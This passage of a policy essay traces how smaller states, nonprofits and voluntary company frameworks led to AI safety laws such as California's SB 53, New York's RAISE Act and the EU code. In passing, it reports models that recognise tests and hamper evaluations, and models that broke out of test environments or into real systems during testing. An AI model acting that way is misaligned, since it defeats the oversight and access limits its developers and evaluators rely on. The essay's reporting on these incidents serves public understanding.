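|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 4 (Belgium, France, Lithuania, Netherlands) | 14, of which 4 were close to adoption | 9 |
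| 2026 | 17 | 4 | 6 |

The two rows are not strictly comparable, because the map counts some countries that have named a coordinator but are still writing guidelines, and a country without an entry may still have a policy. Still, the pace clearly changed. Eight years after the Dutch guideline, only three other members had a full national policy, and ENISA found that the four policies differed strongly. France, for example, uses an article of its defence code to protect people who report flaws. ENISA also dates Belgium's framework to 2012, a year before the Dutch one, so it is hard to argue that these countries simply copied the Netherlands.

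Law explains the later growth better. In December 2022 the EU adopted a directive called NIS2, which requires every member to name a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure and to promote the practice in its national strategy. In 2021 Croatia and Malta had no plans for a policy, but both now have arrangements tied to the directive. Cyprus told ENISA's researchers that it might act because of NIS2, and was still working on its policy when it last updated the map.

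The Dutch may also have influenced the NIS2 directive itself. ENISA named the Netherlands as the EU's leader while governments were still negotiating the directive, and by then the Dutch could point to years of reports that had caused no disaster. If so, their example mattered first to a few willing neighbours and then to the people drafting the law. But this is an inference from the order of events, a kind of evidence that Volden and colleagues showed to be weak.

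### A landmine treaty without the largest armies

The Dutch guideline was easy to adopt. Canada attempted something harder in 1996, after governments had failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in a United Nations forum that required consensus. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists, supplied evidence from clinics and minefields and lobbied governments at home. Because Canada had left the UN forum, no state could veto the ban, but Canada had to go ahead without the United States, Russia and China.

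The treaty forbids members to use, make, store or transfer the mines. According to the Landmine Monitor (2025), a yearly survey of compliance, it had 166 members before the recent departures, and 94 of them have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. These members have adopted the norm in substance, because a destroyed mine cannot be used. The ban also inspired the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, according to the demining charity MAG.

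The conduct of non-members is the better comparison with AI, since frontier developers would not be party to an agreement among middle powers. The United States is the most encouraging case. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that between the treaty and 2024 the United States made no new mines, used mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country towards clearing them. But it had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and President Clinton was an early champion of a ban. American restraint therefore had domestic origins, though the treaty may have strengthened it.

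The record of other non-members is mixed. The Landmine Monitor still lists 12 countries as producers, but only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be making or developing mines. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's government forces have increased their use in the past two years. The norm seems to have had the least effect on the governments that most wanted mines.

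The Mine Ban Treaty has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which its terms do not allow.

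American restraint has weakened too. The United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in late 2024, under President Biden. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on their use and let commanders decide when to deploy mines that switch themselves off. Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The first three countries to leave the treaty did so only in December, too late to explain that figure. In 2024 the worst-hit countries were Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty.

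Finland and its neighbours accepted the ban for years, although Russia had not, because they thought a Russian attack unlikely. In 2022, what they stood to lose to a rival, as the earlier decision rule puts it, suddenly grew. A safety norm among AI developers could likewise last while the companies that reject it are far behind, and break down when one catches up.

The analogy with the landmine ban fails in one important respect, because middle powers have no frontier models to give up. Canada's partners did have landmines, so each country that gave them up reduced the danger whatever the great powers did. If Canada, Norway and Japan banned training dangerous models, they would forbid something that hardly anyone there can do.

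### What Britain and South Korea obtained in Seoul

Britain and South Korea therefore went to the companies directly. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and hosted the second jointly with South Korea, in Seoul, in May 2024. On its opening day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asked each company to:

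1. publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France;
2. set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with input from its home government where appropriate, and monitor how close its models come to them;
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if it could not;
4. give named people the responsibility and resources to carry this out;
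5. tell the public how it was doing, and explain what part outsiders played, if any.

Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. They could also withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public, but were still expected to share more of them with governments or other trusted bodies.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 companies, and four more joined later. The table sorts all 20 by what they published, following METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An asterisk marks the four that joined later.

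| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published before the summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Framework published afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia*, xAI |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The deadline seems to have mattered as well as the promise. All nine of the later companies had published by March 2025, a month after the French summit. Some might have published anyway as the EU prepared its AI rules, though probably not in the same few months.

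The two hosts gave the companies an occasion to sign together, but neither showed them how to write a framework or threatened to shut them out of its market. When companies sign together, none has to be the first to accept a constraint, which removes some of the disadvantage that Navaie described for early adopters of a code. At a summit, each company also learns what its competitors have promised, and any absence is conspicuous. In Granovetter's terms, companies with high thresholds can see many adopters at once.

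The hosts also had an existing practice to promote. In the British press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". METR, which came up with the idea behind the first frameworks, praised the two governments' leadership. So a nonprofit designed the practice, three companies tried it, and two middle powers persuaded others to promise it, with each step making the next more effective.

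Britain and South Korea also had the support of larger powers. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the United States and the European Union among the governments that endorsed the summit's political declaration. American companies that had already made similar promises at the White House risked little by repeating them in Seoul. Britain and South Korea might have found the same companies harder to persuade if the US government had objected.

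### Promises without a penalty

The companies that broke their word faced no consequences. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, published no framework even though the deadline was a summit in its own country. Developers had also been slow to keep earlier promises. Four agreed at Bletchley to let officials test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not provided that access nearly six months later.

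The companies that published frameworks have not always kept to the commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Stelling and colleagues recorded that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of theirs in 2025 without explaining why, although the commitments required public reasons for such changes. Anthropic explained its changes in 2026 at length, but it dropped its general promise to pause, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot contain.

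The governments missed a deadline of their own. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers in Seoul agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and aimed to have proposals ready for the summit in France. The declaration from that summit, in February 2025, contained no such thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

The Seoul text is still useful because others can cite it as a standard, as the 60 British lawmakers did when they complained that Google had released its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Without the text, they could not have accused Google of breaking a specific promise.

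### Singapore's list of research priorities

Singapore invited researchers instead of chief executives. It held meetings on AI safety research in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced an agreed list of problems known as the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from several governments' AI safety institutes.

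The idea behind it is that rivals can cooperate on some research without giving up much. For example, a method for checking whether a model conceals dangerous abilities helps both American and Chinese companies, and neither gains much by keeping it secret. The organisers expect this to be true of research that doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

The first list had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 list adds a fourth, making society more resilient, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also puts more emphasis on open-weight models and on models that can detect when they are being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent access only to what it needs for its task.

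There is no public evidence that either list has changed research spending. No major developer or funder is known to have credited the consensus with a decision to start, stop or expand a project. Such an effect would be hard to detect, since the contributors already work on many of the problems they listed. For instance, models that recognise tests had hampered Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 three months before the second meeting, so on that subject the list followed the research. It would be more convincing evidence if a funder cited the list in a call for proposals and then spent more on a problem it had previously neglected.

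A shared list may also address the wrong obstacle. The 2026 edition acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods but need stronger incentives to use them. Singapore cannot give a company in San Francisco those incentives. It did get Americans and Chinese to put their names to the same technical document while their governments were restricting each other's access to chips and models. That could make a later agreement easier, though no such agreement is known yet.

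### Leicht's case against trying

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks efforts of this kind are mostly a mistake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that AI safety advocates try to use middle powers to change what American and Chinese developers do, and that this no longer works. A developer that finds a foreign rule burdensome can ask the US government to intervene. Leicht grants that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is well designed, but he doubts the EU would enforce it once it became costly for an American company.

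His explanation is that rules from abroad last when mid-level officials settle them quietly and companies build them into their routines before politicians notice. AI is now too prominent for that. Advocates who announce that they want to constrain American companies from outside provoke resistance and make safety measures look to American voters like a foreign imposition. At home, these advocates seem to be using their country's scarce bargaining power on somebody else's problem.

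Leicht would instead have middle powers prepare for AI's effects at home. These countries may be early targets for criminals who use AI, and they cannot tax a foreign developer's profits to support workers who lose their jobs. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

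The record since 2024 supports much of this. Companies made the Seoul commitments when a summit on AI safety was still uncontroversial in Washington, and no later summit has obtained anything as specific from so many companies. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, including those in allied countries, and no middle power had a say. Britain kept its early access to new models that autumn, but only after the White House had reportedly asked companies to withhold it.

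Still, Leicht's argument is mainly about regulation, treaties and pressure. A company can copy a published method without Washington's approval, and politicians have little reason to resent a demonstration. He also leaves out the Seoul commitments, which two governments secured by holding a summit and which produced nine frameworks. Those frameworks are thin, but his case would be stronger if he explained why even they were not worth having.

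### What Brookings and Chatham House propose

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea together have enough money, talent, industrial data and customers to avoid subordination to the United States or China. It mainly proposes that they open their public contracts to one another's suppliers, which would guarantee those suppliers a market. It also advises them to focus on robots and industrial AI in places such as hospitals, ports and power grids, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price.

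Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies. A country can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, align itself with one superpower, pool resources with its neighbours, or spread its risks among several suppliers. The paper concludes that these strategies can bring "durable influence over the global trajectory of AI", partly through the power to shape standards. It gives no case in which a middle power has changed a frontier developer's safety practices through any of them.

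These positions are closer than they look, because Leicht also values bottlenecks in the supply chain. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview with Tom Reed, he describes how allied countries might build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States tried to stop them. He expects they won't, since no treasury would pay for it. Brookings, by contrast, warns against using such supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

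All three attribute some leverage to middle powers but differ over how much there is and how openly to use it. They propose using it mainly to gain access, security and a share of the profits. Hardly anyone in this debate proposes using it to make OpenAI or Google test their models more thoroughly. A government that could demand either early access to a model or better safety tests would probably choose early access.

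### Chips, markets and talent are a form of power

Most of this leverage has nothing to do with example. The table separates the means that middle powers have used or might use.

| Means | Case | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory | Market power |
| Customers | Joint public procurement | Market power |
| Market access | EU rules for AI | Market power backed by law |
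| Talent and ownership | Blocking the sale of a promising laboratory | Market power |
| Invitations | Seoul commitments, Singapore Consensus | Convening |
| Working practices and systems | Dutch disclosure guideline, Apertus | Example |

The same country can appear in more than one row. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands what Chatham House calls a geopolitical bargaining chip. The Netherlands had no such leverage when it published its disclosure guideline in 2013, so it was a small actor then by the definition used here, but it would not be one if it withheld those machines. South Korea makes memory chips that AI developers badly need, but there is no sign that it mentioned them when it asked the companies to sign in Seoul.

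Talent can be a source of power too, though it is easy to lose. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain. If the company had stayed British, ministers might have influenced a leading developer through its ownership, instead of having to invite it to a summit, as they did ten years later.

Using power, such as by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, can achieve more than setting an example, but it is riskier. Leicht warns that such a threat could bring American tariffs or an end to intelligence sharing. Nobody retaliated against the Dutch for their guideline. Using power also tends to require a united coalition, while a country can set an example alone.

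Some advocates hope that open models will give middle powers influence without this risk. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing* argues that middle powers can compete without building rivals to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Switzerland has tried something similar with Apertus, which found followers in Ticino and Singapore but none among the dominant developers.

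Middle powers can set more of an example by how they use AI than by how they build it. A government runs hospitals, courts and tax offices, and can test a model there, publish the failures and explain what it changed. The Dutch began similarly, by accepting reports about the state's own computers. If Estonia showed how it protected its public services from AI-assisted hacking, and what that cost, other countries could copy it without permission from Washington or any company. Leicht recommends something similar, though for middle powers' own protection. Such examples would influence developers only indirectly, for instance if their government customers began to expect the same tests everywhere.

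## How voluntary practices become law

Britain and South Korea had no way to punish companies that broke the promises they made in Seoul, but since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Its attorney general can sue those that don't. METR, a nonprofit, proposed the practice in 2023. Anthropic and then other companies wrote policies along those lines, and about two years after the proposal, legislators wrote the policies' common elements into law. METR needed no power over Google or Meta, because first a company and then a legislature found its work useful.

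### What California copied

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the law's main duties, as set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with what companies were already doing.

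| Duty | Earlier voluntary practice | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risks | Frameworks from twelve companies | The company must follow it, review it every year and justify major changes within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | Model cards and system cards | The report must come out no later than the model |
| Assess risks from models used internally | Very little | The state receives a confidential summary, normally every three months |
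| Report critical safety incidents | Disclosure when a company chose | A limit of 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | A few company policies, such as OpenAI's | A ban on retaliation and an anonymous internal channel |

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

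In the act's opening findings, legislators wrote that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The act also accepts a system card or model card as the required report, so the format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 now has a place in law. The findings don't mention METR. By the time frameworks reached the legislature, they looked like the industry's own idea. That probably made them easier to write into law, and it makes METR's influence harder to trace.

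The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) names three other small actors, all advocacy groups, as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. In a letter of support, Secure AI Project and its allies said that some of the required contents came from a report by experts Newsom had appointed, and that others mirrored Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. This account comes from campaigners, but it is specific. Ranking the largest developers had changed their behavior only slightly, and the index may have had more effect on them through California legislation.

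Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Anthropic also warned that, without a law, companies could have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. In terms of the earlier decision rule, a law that binds every large developer reduces the competitive disadvantage that any one of them faces by following the practice.

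### Copies in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version of 27 March 2026 follows California's law closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). IAPP's *The New Frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after the Brussels effect. The parallel is loose, because Bradford's theory depends on companies wanting access to a market, while New York's legislators borrowed from another state's law.

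New York kept some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. But the act has no whistleblower protections, and legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation before the act became law.

Illinois has copied the same structure in SB 315. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Illinois also requires third-party evaluation, which the other two states had both considered and dropped.

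As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register in New York. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

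### The EU's code of practice

The EU developed a similar list of duties through a different process. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from more than a thousand participants, so academics and nonprofits helped write it directly. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

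*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared that chapter with six American state bills, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine texts call for a safety framework, some form of publication, an assessment of each model's risks and measures to reduce them. CSIS says governments and companies developed these ideas together, which seems fair because each repeatedly borrowed from the other's drafts.

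The EU also added requirements beyond those it copied. Its rules cover smaller models than the American laws do, and they cover risks such as large-scale manipulation. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, which several of them had been disclosing less about. The Allen Institute and the Swiss universities had shown that much fuller disclosure was possible, though there is no evidence that the EU based the requirement on their work.

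| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with safety duties for the most powerful |
| From when | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
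| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so California's maximum fine would barely affect its finances, although a public lawsuit from the attorney general might do more damage. The EU's fines are much larger. For a company with $20 billion in sales, 3% is $600 million. Leicht's doubt still applies, because a fine influences an American company only if it believes the EU would impose it.

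### Promises to the White House

The American government has twice obtained broad safety promises from the leading AI companies without passing a law. In 2023, the Biden administration secured the first set, eight commitments on subjects from testing models to labelling AI-generated images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text, and gave a company a point for each one that its own published documents showed it had met.

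The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple a year later, and the earlier signatories tended to score higher. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all from the first group, took the top six places with at least 60% each, so the six averaged at least 63% and the other ten less than 48%.

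The first group included the largest developers, which had more staff to write documents and more models to write about. Some commitments hardly applied to the later signatories, several of which mostly used other companies' models. Because of these differences, it would be a mistake to credit the early signature itself.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. They had promised to protect their weights but not to disclose how, and a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. The 17% therefore measures what outsiders can verify rather than how safe the weights are. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no means of checking them. The study also doesn't compare each company's practices before and after it signed, so even a high score doesn't show that the promise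 changed anything.

The second set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
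2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

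The accord followed months of disclosures about models that had broken out of their test environments, and the resulting scandal most likely explains its timing. But its contents had precedents, since METR and other outside evaluators had been testing models for over three years and Anthropic's policy already provided for some outside review.

The accord goes further on outside audits than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. Unlike SB 53, though, the accord has no penalty. Its auditors also report to the company's board, so the public may never learn what they found. Gan says such audits could reduce risk by making labs work harder on safety, but expects the effect to be limited while labs are racing each other. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%.

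### Whether the law does the real work

A sceptic could argue that examples matter little and that companies change when the law makes them. The latest index from the Future of Life Institute supports this view, since the five dominant developers expanded their legally required frameworks as deadlines approached, while all but xAI weakened or dropped their promises to pause. No American law required those promises, so this pattern is what one would expect if legal deadlines were driving the companies.

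The order of events makes this a partial explanation. All five had published a framework or a draft by March 2025. SB 53 became a transparency measure only that July, when its author, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded it (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the EU enacted the AI Act. Companies may still have written frameworks partly to head off regulation, which many people expected in 2023. But the threat of a law doesn't explain what the frameworks contain, and the companies took much of that from one another.

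Legal coverage also does not guarantee a public document. Mistral signed the EU's code, yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. The code asks companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and to publish a summary only if that helps manage the risks, so Mistral may have complied without publishing its framework.

Law makes it harder for companies to excuse late or missing documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card and described the model as a preview. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a covered model when it makes the model available to a third party, whatever it calls the release, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.4 Pro, that it was an existing model with extra computing power, might still be valid under the act, which requires a new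 report for a "substantially modified" model but lets each developer explain in its own framework how it decides what counts.

### A tested model or a low standard

Legislators might have had nothing to enforce without the voluntary frameworks. In 2024 Senator Wiener wrote a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and barred the release of models with unreasonable risks. It passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which mostly required things that leading companies already did. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills have stalled and modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

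This comparison is imperfect because SB 1047 also differed in its penalties and reach, and Newsom's experts issued their report between the two bills. Still, when another company calls the duty impossible, a legislator can point to the policies Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

The objection is that a company that writes the first version also sets the standard. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to risk thresholds and safeguards, but no state official decides whether the thresholds are low enough. The final amendments weakened the bill further. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening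 to lobbying by the technology industry. Business groups still objected that the bill was too harsh because a paperwork error could cost $1 million.

One amendment already looks like a mistake. It limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which for a loss of control means death or injury. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Nobody was hurt, so the act probably did not require the company to report these incidents, even though they were among the failures that led to the White House accord.

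The act may also discourage firm promises, because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework but not for promising less. This gives lawyers at every covered company a reason to write "may" rather than "will". Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The law was probably not the main reason, since Karnofsky had been pushing for that change for a year.

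People who work on these rules also move between the organisations involved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the contributors to a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the California office that receives incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic. Such moves spread expertise but make it harder to tell whose standard the law contains.

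However, lawmakers have kept revising the first version. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect model weights, a requirement that Anthropic's proposal to legislators left out. New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois restored outside evaluation. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks and broader incident reporting, but that California still doesn't require audits of developers.

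The greater danger of a fixed low standard comes from federal law. The Trump administration wants a national law that would override state laws, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress copied the text of SB 53 and stopped states from adding to it, the terms that companies accepted in 2025 could last for years.

A company that adopts a practice voluntarily can give legislators wording for a law and evidence that the practice is workable, which they would struggle to produce alone. Enforcement can then reach companies that ignore the example and protect those that follow it from being undercut. Neither example nor enforcement has yet made a leading developer accept a long delay, because no company has demonstrated one and none of the three American laws requires it.

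Outside evaluation is following the same sequence as the frameworks, about two years later. Nonprofits have worked out how to do it, the leading companies have promised it but face no penalty for breaking that promise, and one state has made it compulsory. The terms that METR and other evaluators accept today, such as whether a company may edit their findings, could shape audit laws, because legislators who want a tested model will find those terms already in use.
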